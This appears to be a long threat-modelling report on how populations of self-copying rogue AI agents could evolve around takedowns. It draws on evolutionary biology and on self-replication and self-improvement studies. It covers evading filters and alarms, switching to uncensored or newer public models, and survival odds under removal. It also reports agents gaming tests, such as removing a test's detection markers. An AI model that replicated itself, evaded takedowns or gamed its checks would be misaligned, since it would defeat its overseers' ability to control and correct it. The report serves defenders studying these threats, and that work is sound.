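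Random mutation is a poor way to improve a model's weights. Hintze evolved 400 populations of tiny models that copied their own weights with random mutations, for up to 5,000 generations. Their task was to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. The surviving models' average accuracy rose only from 50% to between 57% and 60%, because most mutations that had any effect damaged the copying program. At the highest mutation rate most populations died out, and twelve others stopped evolving after a change disabled the line of code that made the mutations. In a separate experiment, Hintze let a lineage vary mainly the 64 letters that controlled its play, and it reached a perfect score in 107 steps, which took 75 minutes on one GPU.

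Retraining is a slow and incomplete way to pass on learning. Hintze had a model with 0.6 billion parameters train a new model on its output. After two billion tokens, which take about two days on an Nvidia H200, the new model had recovered only about a third of the original's lead over random guessing on standard tests. A lineage can avoid this loss by copying the weights exactly and changing the notes, prompts or code around them.

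### Prompts that evolved in a simulated market

Blind selection can change prompts quickly, even in a very small population. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment in which twenty agents answered arithmetic questions for 25 rounds. All ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 per answer. One market fined agents 500 for a wrong answer, and another charged them one unit for each token they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new agent, whose prompt was rewritten from that of one of the five most profitable survivors. The agents never learned the rules or their results, so they could not plan for the market. The model that rewrote the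 prompts was told only to vary them.

Over ten runs, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in the market that penalised errors. In the market that charged for tokens, it fell from 37% to 10%, although that market did not penalise accuracy. Agents that wrote less also worked through fewer steps, so selection for short answers made them less accurate. In eight of these ten runs, all the surviving agents descended from a single founder.

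In a third set of runs, which removed agents at random, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. This rise was not statistically significant, but it suggests that rewriting alone may improve the prompts. The gap between the final accuracies, 94% with selection and 67% without, is therefore a better measure of selection's effect than the full rise from 37% to 94%.

These changes needed very little turnover. The market that penalized errors replaced an average of 0.74 agents per round, or about 18 over the whole run, fewer than the twenty it started with. The market that charged for tokens replaced about 50. Selection was harsh, and part of the change came from selection among the twenty starting prompts, which already differed. Evading security software is also much harder than changing the length of answers. Still, a language model that rewrites the entire prompt at each copying is likely to produce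 a far larger share of useful variants than random mutation would, so the illustrative U of 0.001 may be much too low for changes of this kind.

### Lo and Zhao's ranking

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, November 2026) compares selection alone, selection with inherited learning, and selection with both inherited learning and directed search. In the model, each individual chooses one of two actions, and in each generation only one action lets anyone reproduce. A lineage grows fastest in the long run if it divides its members between the actions in proportion to how often each one succeeds. The environment then changes so that an action that used to succeed 40% of the time succeeds 60%, and only one individual in 10,000 already behaves in the way that suits the new odds.

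In their numerical example, learning closes 10% of the remaining gap between old and best behaviour in each generation. Each variant made by directed search first closes a random share of the gap, up to half. The table shows how long the population takes on average to recover 99% of the growth it lost to the change. The conversions into time use two of the generation times given earlier.

| Way of adapting | Generations | At 54 minutes each | At 1 day each |
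|---|---|---|---|
| Selection alone | 145 | 5.4 days | 145 days |
| With inherited learning | 22 | 20 hours | 22 days |
| With learning and one search variant per generation | 6.2 | 5.6 hours | 6 days |

At one generation per day, selection alone would take far longer than a 30-day countermeasure cycle, while the other two would finish within it. Further search has diminishing returns. Using ten variants per generation instead of one cut the time from 6.2 generations to 3.9.

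The ranking holds only if learning is effective enough. Let λ be the share of the gap that learning closes per generation and Δ the advantage in log growth of individuals who are already adapted. Lo and Zhao's condition is

λ > 1 − e^(−Δ)

In their example Δ is 0.081, so learning has to close more than 7.8% of the gap per generation to be sure of outpacing selection. The threshold is much higher against a strong defence. With an advantage of 1.1, as in the filter example, learning would have to close more than two-thirds of the gap per generation. Selection alone may be the fastest way to adapt where a resistant variant already exists and defenders remove nearly everything else.

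Lo and Zhao also assume that every variant is an improvement and that an outside evaluator always identifies the best one. Their model has no mutation, so selection can only spread behaviour that is already present. This makes selection alone look weaker than it would be with a steady supply of new variants.

These results are measured in generations, and search can make each generation longer. Suppose a lineage on TV boxes has a generation time of one day and tests two variants per generation, one after the other, with 100,000 tokens each. The tests add six days to every generation, so the population needs 4.9 generations of seven days, or 34 days, compared with 22 days for inherited learning without search. On a B300, with a generation time of 54 minutes, the same tests add only seven minutes, and the population needs 5 hours with search instead of 20 without it. Directed search therefore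 helps a lineage on good hardware but could slow down a lineage on cheap devices, unless that lineage can run many tests in parallel.

### When search aims at the wrong target

An agent that tests its own variants needs a test that matches the real world. The agent might run each variant against a copy of a common antivirus program and keep the one that triggers the fewest alarms. If most takedowns come from people who watch network traffic, this search makes the agent better at evading antivirus software, which isn't the main threat to it.

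Lo and Zhao prove that in such a case the agent approaches the wrong target as fast as it would have approached the right one. Testing more variants gets it there sooner, and part of the growth loss is permanent. They cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which one agent was tested on whether it invented tool results. It got a perfect score by removing the markers that the test used to detect invented results.

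Natural selection still corrects the population if some copies already behave the right way, because real takedowns determine which copies survive. The correction is slow when the mistake is small. If the best behaviour is 0.60 and the search aims at 0.55, Lo and Zhao's formula gives a correction rate about one-sixteenth of the rate for selection alone in their main example. A lineage that tested variants by its actual losses would avoid this error, but it would have to lose copies to get each result.

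## How much useful variety exists before any defence is applied?

Biologists use the term standing variation for inherited differences that exist in a population before its environment changes. Standing variation can speed up adaptation because the population doesn't have to wait for a resistant variant to arise, and because several copies of that variant may exist from the start.

Suppose a new defence is applied to 10,000 copies and only one particular change gets past it. If two in every million new copies carry that change, it arises about once every 50 generations. With an advantage of 0.1, it survives early loss only 18% of the time, so a lasting resistant variant takes about 280 generations to appear on average. That is ten days at 54 minutes per generation and nine months at one generation per day. If ten copies already carry the change when the defence is applied, there is an 86%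 chance that at least one founds a lasting lineage. The variant then reaches half the population in 69 generations, compared with 92 when it starts from a single copy.

### The chance that a resistant variant is already present

Joachim Hermisson and Pleuni Pennings (2005), in *Soft Sweeps*, derived the probability that a population adapts from standing variation. Their formula is for organisms with two copies of each gene. For programs, which have one set of inherited files, it becomes

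P ≈ 1 − e^(−Θ ln(1 + R)), with Θ = 2Nu and R = 2Nb ÷ (2Nc + 1)

N is the number of copies, u is the probability that a new copy carries the resistant change, b is the variant's advantage once the defence is in place, and c is its disadvantage before then. Θ measures how often the variant arises. R compares b with the earlier disadvantage and random losses that kept the variant rare. The table gives P for N = 10,000 and b = 0.1.

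| Chance per new copy (u) | Θ | No earlier cost | Cost of 0.01 | Cost of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in 10 million | 0.004 | 3% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 2 in a million | 0.04 | 26% | 9% | 3% |
| 2 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 95% | 62% | 24% |

Hermisson and Pennings simulated the same three values of Θ and found the formula quite accurate. The formula is less reliable for very large advantages, such as the 1.1 in the filter example.

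The average number of resistant copies can be misleading. With a u of 2 in a million and a fitness disadvantage of 0.01, the population contains two resistant copies on average, but it contains none about 86% of the time and about 14 the rest of the time.

The same theory gives the number of generations of new variants that would be worth as much as the existing stock:

generations = ln(1 + R) ÷ b

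In the example, new variants take 76 generations to offer as many chances as the existing stock if the variant had no earlier disadvantage, 24 if the disadvantage was 0.01 and 7 if it was 0.1, whatever the value of u. Standing variation therefore matters most to slow lineages. A lineage with one generation per day completes only 30 generations in a 30-day countermeasure cycle, so a variant with no earlier disadvantage is more likely to come from the existing stock than to arise during the cycle. A lineage with one generation every 54 minutes completes about 800 in the same period, so new variants offer roughly ten times as many chances as the stock does.

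These figures are for populations that have had a long time to build up variation. Hermisson and Pennings ran each simulated population for 150,000 generations before changing its environment. Unless its copies had edited themselves heavily, a lineage that began with one escaped agent a few weeks ago would have almost no variation of its own and would have to get it from somewhere else.

### Evidence from living populations

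Wild populations can also gain useful variants by interbreeding with populations in other environments, or even with other species (Barrett and Schluter, 2008, *Adaptation from standing genetic variation*). These variants have another advantage over new mutations, because they may already have undergone selection under similar conditions.

Barrett and Schluter give the example of DDT resistance in fruit flies outside Africa. When a new mutation spreads quickly, it carries its neighbouring DNA with it and wipes out variation over a wide stretch of the genome. The stretch of reduced variation around the resistance gene was narrower than expected, which suggests that the variant was present before anyone sprayed DDT. They warn that changes in population size can produce similar patterns.

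Later studies have found the same thing in other species. *Genome-wide Parallelism Underlies Rapid Freshwater Adaptation Fueled by Standing Genetic Variation* examined a fish that had moved from an estuary into fresh water. The estuary population, which had long lived with changing salinity, already carried the freshwater variant at 99.7% of the 2,980 sites in the genome that probably helped the fish adapt.

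Biologists still disagree about how often adaptation in nature uses existing variants rather than new mutations. *Soft Sweeps Are the Dominant Mode of Adaptation in the Human Genome* concluded that most recent human adaptation used existing variants. Harris, Sackman and Jensen (2018), in *On the unfounded enthusiasm for soft selective sweeps II*, replied that the kind of method it used has an extremely high false-positive rate. Laboratory experiments avoid most of this problem because researchers know what the founding population contained. In the yeast experiments that *Embracing Complexity* reviews, existing variants responded to selection first, and new mutations were not the main cause of adaptation.

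### The public stock of models

A rogue AI could draw on published models. In autumn 2026, Hugging Face's *Models* page listed 3,192,960 of them. Some are base models, trained from scratch. Most of the variety comes from derivatives, including fine-tuned versions, trained further for a particular purpose, and quantised versions, which need less memory.

The total number of models on Hugging Face overstates how many are useful. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese summary of Hugging Face's summer report, reports that the site added 530,000 models in seven months, or about 2,500 a day. But 85.6% of all models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5% of models accounted for 99.2% of downloads. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, a hand-picked index of important open models, listed 817 models from 270 organisations in September.

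Compressed versions of models appear quickly and can be downloaded more than the originals. On Hugging Face, a new model, Flint, had 14,000 downloads, while a compressed version last updated within a day of the original had 178,000. Such versions matter to a lineage that has to run on weak hardware.

Published models already differ in how often they refuse to attack, which would affect a copy's fitness because a copy that refuses leaves no descendants. In the self-replication experiments, Air and colleagues recorded refusals in 77 of 124 runs with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on the first target, but in none of 31 runs with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Fine-tuning can remove refusals altogether, and Hugging Face's list of trending models included several versions labelled "uncensored".

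Nobody seems to have counted the available scaffolds and prompts, though they may matter as much as the weights. Air and colleagues cite a finding that small open-weight models with well-designed scaffolds can match leading models on some cybersecurity tasks. Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market started with twenty different prompts, which were standing variation in the strict sense.

### Family trees of nearly two million models

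*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced descent among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One tree starts with a model from IBM and contains 147 models over five generations. The IBM model has eighteen direct descendants, five fine-tuned and thirteen quantised, and only two of the fine-tuned ones have descendants of their own. The deepest lineages on the site reach almost 40 generations.

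Laufer and colleagues measured inheritance by comparing the models' metadata, the short labels that record details such as licence, language and task. The licence changed in 15% of 320,065 parent–child pairs, and the task changed in 23% of pairs. As expected, related models resembled each other more than random pairs did. Surprisingly, two models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent.

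Random mutation would instead make siblings differ more from each other than from their parent. If two offspring each differ from their parent in three random ways, they will usually differ from each other in about six. Siblings can be closer to each other than to the parent only if they tend to change in the same direction. The licences, for example, drifted from restrictive towards permissive, and 84% of licence changes fitted a single ordering.

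If fine-tuning changes behaviour in the same way, a thousand derivatives of one model contain less variety than a thousand random changes would. But the study measured labels and documentation, not weights or behaviour. A new licence doesn't make a program harder to detect, and some of the resemblance between siblings may come from software that fills in the labels automatically. The 15% and 23% are therefore not estimates of U, the rate of beneficial variants.

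### Few ancestors, similar mistakes

Many public models are derived from a few base models. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's summer count of 151,448 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family and 82,506 from Google's models. By the end of November the Qwen figure had passed 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported in August that Alibaba's own count was more than 300,000. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* found that fine-tuned models became more concentrated in five base-model families during 2025, even as many more organisations released open models.

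Many models with shared ancestry can provide as little useful variety as a few unrelated ones. Suppose each of 100 models has a 1% chance of getting past a new defence. If the chances are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one model gets past it. If the models belong to five families and each family succeeds or fails as a whole, that chance is 5%.

Real models fall somewhere between these extremes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models from Hugging Face on multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time. In a second set of 71 models, they did so 60% of the time. Both rates are at least about double what chance would produce. One pair of Llama models, the second built on a close relative of the first, gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions they both missed.

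Models from different developers also fail alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. A standard formula converts a correlation r among n forecasters into an equivalent number of independent ones:

independent equivalents = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

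The three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to 2.1. Adding more equally similar models would never raise the models' figure above 1.3.

A rogue lineage may have even less useful variety as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities rise, and that even a different internal design may not add much diversity. The paper presents this as a danger because an AI supervising another may miss the same things the other misses. It would also help defenders against rogue AI, since a decoy that fools one capable model would be more likely to fool the others.

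These tests used exam questions and forecasts, though, so they are only indirect evidence about traps and intrusions. Resistance also depends on exceptions rather than averages, because a single model that ignores the decoy can be enough for a lineage to survive. Even at 42% agreement, two models that are both wrong give different answers more than half the time.

### Switching to a different model

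An AI agent can download a better model that somebody else has just published, start it with the old scaffold, prompt and notes, and so continue the lineage with different weights. This is close to replacing a whole genome, which no microbe can do, though bacteria can pick up a few genes from their neighbours. Some agents in the Palisade experiments downloaded public weights, but only the weights they had been told to copy.

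A newer model can be much better at copying itself. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B never produced a working copy in those experiments, but its successor of the same size did so in 13% of runs. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months, and that the length of the tasks they can complete doubles every 3.9 months. At that rate, task length grows by about 19% in a 30-day countermeasure cycle, even without any selection or experimentation by the lineage.

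Hardware limits which models a lineage can move to. In each of the first seven months of 2026, the largest open model that Chinese laboratories released had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion parameters, according to 华尔街见闻. None of these would fit on the single-GPU servers in the Palisade experiments, let alone on TV boxes. A lineage on such servers could more easily move to Qwen3.8-27B, which Alibaba released in August. It is about the same size as the model that copied itself across three continents.

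A new model may also refuse the instructions it inherits, or work badly with notes written for the old one. Because the release is public, defenders can download it the same day and test their defences against it.

### Resistance to a particular defence

In Hermisson and Pennings's formula, u includes only changes that get past the defence in question. Three million models can therefore contain a great deal of useful variety against one defence and none against another that stops them all.

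| Defence | What would get past it | Is it in the public stock? |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking exact copies of a known model file | Any fine-tuned or newly compressed version | Yes, in very large numbers |
| A decoy that exploits a mistake typical of one model family | A model that doesn't make the mistake | Probably, but from few independent ancestors |
| Alarms for network scanning and unusual GPU use | A scaffold that produces less of both | Unknown; a new model alone may not help |
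| Patching the security hole that the copies use | Another way in | Only if a model is skilled enough to find one |

The Palisade copies show the difference between the first and third rows. Their folder locations, start-up scripts and configuration files varied, which would defeat a search for one fixed pattern. But every successful copy had to start a model server on a GPU, so an alarm for unexpected model servers could have caught them all.

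People who publish models also select for different traits than takedowns do. They want models that are capable, cheap to run and willing to follow instructions, and some of these traits would happen to help a rogue lineage. The estuary fish had already lived in nearly fresh water, but no published model is known to come from a population that survived takedowns.

Finally, a model on a public site adds to the population's variety only once a copy is running it. If 100 of 10,000 copies already run a different model that resists the new defence, at least one of their lineages will almost certainly survive, even with an advantage of only 0.1. If all 10,000 run the same model, an agent has to notice that copies are disappearing, choose a replacement and test it, all while the agent itself is still running. At the testing speed calculated earlier, fifteen TV boxes could try only about 10 of the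 three million models in a month.

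## Does adaptation slow down as a lineage improves?

The adaptation speeds in earlier sections are mostly based on the assumption that each new beneficial variant helps as much as the one before. In laboratory populations, later improvements usually help much less, so adaptation slows sharply while the environment stays the same.

### Twelve populations of bacteria

The longest record comes from an experiment that the biologist Richard Lenski began in 1988 with twelve populations of *Escherichia coli*, all descended from one strain. Lenski explains in *Revisiting the Design of the Long-Term Evolution Experiment with Escherichia coli* that researchers move 0.1 millilitres of each culture into 9.9 millilitres of fresh medium every day. The bacteria then multiply a hundredfold before the glucose runs out, which takes about 6.6 generations (log₂ 100). The populations have now passed 75,000 generations.

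Every 500 generations, the researchers freeze a sample of each population. The frozen bacteria stay alive, so an ancestor can later compete with its descendants in the same flask. Fitness in this experiment is the descendants' growth rate divided by the ancestor's, so a fitness of 1.5 means the descendants grow 1.5 times as fast.

In 2013 Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski fitted two curves to 50,000 generations of these measurements. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, give both, where w is average fitness and t is the number of generations:

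curve with a ceiling: w = 1 + 0.7007 × t ÷ (t + 4431)

power law: w = (1 + 0.00515 × t)^0.095

The first curve levels off at about 1.7. The second, a power law, has no maximum, but each further gain takes longer than the last. Both fitted well, but the power law fitted better. The difference was clearest when the researchers fitted the curves to only the first 20,000 generations and used them to predict later gains. The first curve underestimated those gains, while the power law predicted them accurately. Lenski and colleagues then ran more than 1,100 new competitions, which showed that nine of the populations had gained 5.1% on average between generations 40,000 and 60,000. The power law had predicted 3.9% and the first curve 1.3%.

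Nobody has measured such a curve for self-copying AI. The table illustrates how much a lineage would gain in a 30-day countermeasure cycle if it followed the bacteria's power law.

| Generations already completed | Gain at 54 minutes per generation | Gain at 1 day per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 1.4% |
| 2,000 | 3% | 0.13% |
| 10,000 | 0.7% | 0.03% |
| 50,000 | 0.15% | 0.006% |

On this curve, a short generation time helps less than in the earlier calculations. After a year, the faster lineage has completed 27 times as many generations as the slower one but gained only about four times as much (45% against 11%).

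Genetic change in the bacteria stayed rapid and almost steady while their fitness gains shrank, according to *Dynamics of genetic variation in transcription factors*. It reused data from *The Dynamics of Molecular Evolution Over 60,000 Generations*, for which Good, McDonald and colleagues (2017) sequenced all twelve populations every 500 generations. In one population, almost all the mutations that spread in the first 20,000 generations seem to have been beneficial, so the bacteria were still finding improvements, but smaller ones. If a rogue lineage behaved like this, its files would keep changing after it had nearly stopped improving, and defenders who search for known files would have to keep updating their lists.

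### Why the same change helps less

Biologists call the main explanation diminishing returns, which means that the same beneficial change helps a fitter organism less. Two teams tested this in 2011 by putting individual mutations into strains of different fitness.

Chou, Chiu and colleagues (2011), in *Diminishing Returns Epistasis Among Beneficial Mutations Decelerates Adaptation*, replaced part of the metabolism of a methanol-feeding bacterium with a pathway from another species, which cut its growth to a third of the normal rate. Over 600 generations, eight populations of the engineered strain gained 67% in fitness on average. They sorted the mutations of one evolved strain into four sets and built all 16 combinations. Every set increased fitness in every combination, but three of the four helped less when the strain was already fitter. Khan, Dinh and colleagues (2011), in *Negative Epistasis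 Between Beneficial Mutations in an Evolving Bacterial Population*, found the same pattern for four of the first five mutations to take over a population of *E. coli*, while the fifth helped fitter strains more.

Chou and colleagues could also explain the pattern. Their engineered bacteria made too much of the foreign protein, which lowered their fitness by about 14%. If one mutation removes two-thirds of that loss, it restores about 9 percentage points, and a second that removes two-thirds of the remainder restores only 3. Fixing an agent's failures should bring similarly shrinking gains. The inherited notes in Anthropic's tests cut the average number of attempts needed to set up a model from 2.2 to 1.2. Since setup takes at least one attempt, perfect notes could eliminate only another 0.2.

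*Global Epistasis Makes Adaptation Predictable Despite Sequence-Level Stochasticity* (Kryazhimskiy, Rice and colleagues, 2014) describes a larger experiment, in yeast, that tested whether fitness alone predicts how fast a population will adapt. Ten populations from each of 64 closely related founders evolved for 500 generations. Descendants of less fit founders improved faster. A founder's fitness explained 46% of the variation in later gains, while its particular mutations explained only 4%. Populations from fit and unfit founders acquired about the same number of mutations likely to affect how the cell works, but mostly different ones. If AI lineages resemble yeast in this respect, defenders could use a lineage's current fitness to estimate how fast it will adapt, but could not predict which change it will make next.

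The slowing curve alone is weaker evidence than these direct tests, because *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) found that models without any direct interaction between mutations can produce a similar curve. *An individual-based model for the Lenski experiment* (González Casanova, Kurt and colleagues, 2015) derived a power law from the daily transfers alone. Faster-growing bacteria use up the glucose sooner, so a given advantage has less time to act each day. A rogue AI lineage would have no such daily cycle, so this part of the slowdown might not apply to it. But diminishing returns are widespread. *Evolution of resistance under alternative models of selective interference* cites experiments that found them in bacteria, fungi and viruses, including some on the evolution of resistance.

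### A large step after 15 years

Rare changes can interrupt the slowdown. The medium in Lenski's experiment also contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't eat when oxygen is present. After 15 years, cells in one of the twelve populations evolved the ability to eat it, and their descendants came to dominate that population (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018, *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*). None of the other eleven had evolved it by generation 75,000. Lenski and colleagues left this population out of their 2015 measurements, so the 5.1% gain describes only populations without this ability.

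Fifteen years of daily transfers amount to more than 30,000 generations, which would take over three years at 54 minutes each. Each flask holds about 500 million cells by the end of each day, far more than the number of copies a rogue AI could run. An AI lineage that relied on blind change might therefore take even longer to make a comparable step.

But Lenski notes that the bacteria in his flasks had no chance to acquire genes from other species. The few wild *E. coli* strains that eat citrate apparently got the ability that way, through plasmids. An agent with internet access can copy a missing function from public code or switch to a newly released model. Large steps could therefore be much more common in AI lineages than in these bacteria.

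### Agents that rewrite their own code

The closest published counterpart in AI is the improvement curve of an agent that edits its own scaffold, the code around the underlying model. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports an early example, in which coding agents could change only the scaffold while the model stayed fixed. In 80 iterations, which took about two weeks, the best score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing faults in real software, rose from 20% to 50%, an average of about 0.4 percentage points per iteration. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 31%. The gains soon tapered off in a comparison run in which the original agent, not its improved descendants, made every change. Zhang and colleagues left open whether a longer run would have brought further gains.

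By 2026 the same approach worked on AI research. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², in which one agent proposes new versions of a research agent's code. A new version replaces the current one only if it gets a higher grade on hidden data. In eight days, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749.

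The accepted rewrites came at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. The longer waits after step 6 don't by themselves show diminishing returns, because new records become rarer over time even when nothing improves. If 100 equally good agents differed only by luck, an average of about four of the 99 after the first would beat every earlier agent, mostly early on. Two repeat runs accepted two and four rewrites, which is no more than luck would produce.

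Tests not used for selection are better evidence. The step-85 agent matched or beat the engineers' agent on all four of these tests, so the improvement was real. But on two of them, the step-47 agent did better than the step-85 agent, so the last 38 steps brought no further gain there.

Srikanth and colleagues also tested whether an improved agent is better at making improvements. They started six more runs of 50 steps from the step-47 agent. That agent proposed the changes in three runs, and the engineers' agent proposed them in the other three. The final grades averaged 0.780 with the step-47 agent and 0.782 with the engineers' agent. The step-47 agent got close to its final grade in about 20 steps, compared with 40 for the engineers' agent, but three runs each were too few to establish a difference. Both averages are close to the first run's 0.778, which may mean that little more improvement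 was possible with the same model and tasks.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models self-improvement as a balance between two effects. A more capable AI makes research more productive, but further improvement also gets harder. In Lenski's bacteria, the closest parallel to the first effect was the higher mutation rate that several populations evolved, which sped up their gains. AIDE² has not yet shown which effect is stronger in self-rewriting agents.

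### Benchmark scores and survival

A higher score may not increase the number of surviving copies. In the Palisade experiments, Claude Opus 4 broke in every time but got a model working only twice. Improving at breaking in would therefore have made no difference, while two more successful installations would have doubled the number of copies.

A score can also rise without any practical benefit. Srikanth and colleagues had their agents speed up small programs used in AI training, then checked whether the gains held in real training jobs. The original agent exploited the speed test in 55% of cases, raising its score without a matching benefit in training. The rate fell to 32% for the final agent, although nobody had selected for or against this behaviour.

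A bad change also does less harm to a lineage in a benchmark. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps weaker agents in an archive and can return to them later. Two ancestors of its best agent on SWE-bench scored worse than their own parents. Outside the laboratory, defenders might remove a weaker copy before it produced a better successor, unless the lineage kept backups.

### When a new defence moves the target

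Lenski deliberately kept the bacteria's environment constant, and the benchmark tasks did not change during a run. But defenders change the environment each time they introduce a new defence, which can restart rapid gains. In *Conserved rod-to-spherical shape transitions in Escherichia coli through primordial experimental adaptations*, six lineages of *E. coli* adapted to an unfamiliar nutrient. Their fitness rose quickly for about 500 generations, then stayed fairly level for another 500. When the researchers returned them to glucose, all six improved rapidly again.

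In the model that Lo and Zhao use to compare ways of adapting, the growth a lineage loses is roughly proportional to the square of the distance between its behaviour and the best possible behaviour. In their main example, the distance is 0.2 and the loss is 0.081 in log growth per generation. Halving the distance cuts the loss to 0.020, and halving it again cuts it to 0.005, which leaves little to gain from further improvement. If a new defence then changes which behaviour is best and the distance returns to 0.2, the lineage has sixteen times as much growth to recover as it did just before the change.

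How far a defence sets a lineage back depends on how many of the lineage's earlier improvements stop working. Blocking a known model file leaves the copies just as good at finding servers, but patching the only security hole they can use makes most of their other skills useless for spreading. Improvements to a scaffold can still help after the model changes. When Zhang and colleagues ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the scaffold that had evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19% with the original scaffold.

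Even if a lineage adapts faster after a new defence, it may still adapt too late. The filter in the first section's example would halve the number of ordinary copies every generation, and they would have to double their fitness just to stop the decline.

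## When can a shrinking population adapt in time to survive?

A population of copies shrinks when it loses copies faster than it adds them. *Ecology of AI Agents*, which Erin Crawley and Hidenori Tanaka published in October 2026, turns this into a threshold. In the basic model, every copy keeps trying to set up new ones. Let N be the number of copies, q the chance that an attempt succeeds, κ the number of copies that a success adds, and μ the share of existing copies that the population loses during one attempt. Then

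change in N per attempt = N × (κq − μ)

The population shrinks when q is below μ/κ. The best open-weight model in the Palisade experiments succeeded in one attempt out of three. If each success adds one copy, then to shrink the population, defenders must remove more than a third of all copies in the time one attempt takes. Copies must therefore survive less than 2.7 hours on average if an attempt takes 54 minutes, or less than three days if it takes a day. If each success added two copies, defenders would have to remove more than two-thirds of all copies during an attempt.

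The size of the population makes no difference here. Ten copies and ten thousand shrink by the same percentage.

### A critical size for cooperating agents

Size matters once agents work together. In Crawley and Tanaka's second model, the whole population makes one joint attempt at a time, and a success lets every member add copies, as when one agent finds a security hole that all can use. A larger group can search more routes and pool what it finds, so its chance of success p rises with N:

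p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (N/N₁)^(−β)

Here p₁ is the success rate of a test group of N₁ agents, and β measures how much extra agents help. Setting p(N) equal to μ/κ gives the critical size:

critical size = N₁ × [(1 − p₁) ÷ (1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β)

A population below the critical size dies out, and one above it grows. In the paper's example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time, μ/κ is 20% and β is 0.035, so each doubling of the group cuts its failure rate by only about 2.4%. The critical size is then 463 agents. A laboratory that tested 16 agents would see the population shrink, although a population of 500 of the same agents would grow.

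The result is very sensitive to its inputs. Crawley and Tanaka estimated β from OpenAI's scores for groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents that wrote exploits for known software flaws. Their estimates ranged from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the agents did.

| Change to the example | Critical size |
|---|---|
| None | 463 |
| β of 0.069 | 88 |
| β of 0.025 | 1,780 |
| Useful work grows more slowly than the group (as N^0.72) | 1,714 |
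| μ/κ of 25% instead of 20% | 2,930 |

Each estimate of β is based on three data points, and writing an exploit is only part of setting up a copy. If coordination becomes a bottleneck, there may be no critical size, in which case every population shrinks.

In the last row, a modest increase in losses raises the critical size sixfold, which helps defenders. Once defenders push a population below the critical size, it shrinks even if takedowns don't increase further. But the decline is slow at first. In the original example, where each success adds one copy per member, a population of 400 would lose only 0.4% per attempt, which leaves it plenty of time to adapt.

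### The chance of rescue

A shrinking population can recover if a variant that can grow under the new conditions spreads before the last copies disappear. Biologists call this evolutionary rescue. Gomulkiewicz and Holt coined the term in 1995, according to *Impacts of limits to adaptation on population and community persistence* (Chevin and Bridle, 2025). In 2008, Allen Orr and Robert Unckless calculated the probability of rescue after a sudden change that a single mutation can overcome. *The Population Genetics of Evolutionary Rescue* (Orr and Unckless, 2014) explains the parts of the calculation.

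Suppose a takedown begins with N₀ copies and their number then falls by a fraction r per generation. The population has N₀ copies in the first generation, N₀(1 − r) in the second and so on, for a total of N₀/r before it dies out. If each copy has a chance u per generation of producing a rescuing variant, the expected number of such variants is N₀u/r.

Most of them vanish by bad luck while they are still rare. A variant that grows by a small fraction g per generation escapes this with a probability of about 2g. The chance that at least one variant succeeds is therefore

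P ≈ 1 − e^(−2gN₀u/r)

The table uses 10,000 copies, a u of 1 in 10,000 and a g of 0.1.

| Decline per generation (r) | Expected rescuing variants | Chance of rescue | Generations until about one ordinary copy is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 33% | 13 |
| 20% | 5 | 63% | 41 |
| 5% | 20 | 98% | 180 |

A slow takedown gives the population ten times as many chances to adapt as a fast one, even though both would eventually remove every ordinary copy. Doubling the rate of decline, r, changes the chance of rescue as much as halving the starting population, so defenders who notice a lineage late can compensate by removing it faster.

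The chance of rescue depends on how much the population declines per generation, whereas defenders measure takedowns per day. If takedowns halve the population every day, a lineage with one-day generations has a 33% chance of rescue. With 54-minute generations, the same takedowns remove only 2.6% of the population per generation, and the chance of rescue rises above 99.9% if u and g per generation stay the same.

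The table also applies only if a faster takedown removes ordinary copies more quickly without slowing the variant's growth. If the takedown also stops the variant from growing, rescue is impossible. Chevin and Bridle note that new mutations can rescue a population only within a fairly narrow range of stress, because the population survives milder stress without them and no available mutation is enough under harsher stress.

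A faster takedown does little to stop variants that already exist. If ten of the 10,000 copies carry the rescuing change from the start, the chance of rescue in the fast takedown rises from 33% to 91%. Orr and Unckless show that rescue is more likely to come from existing variants than from new ones when the existing variants' starting share exceeds u/r. That threshold is 2 copies in 10,000 for the fast takedown and 20 in 10,000 for the slow one.

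### A decline that looks like success

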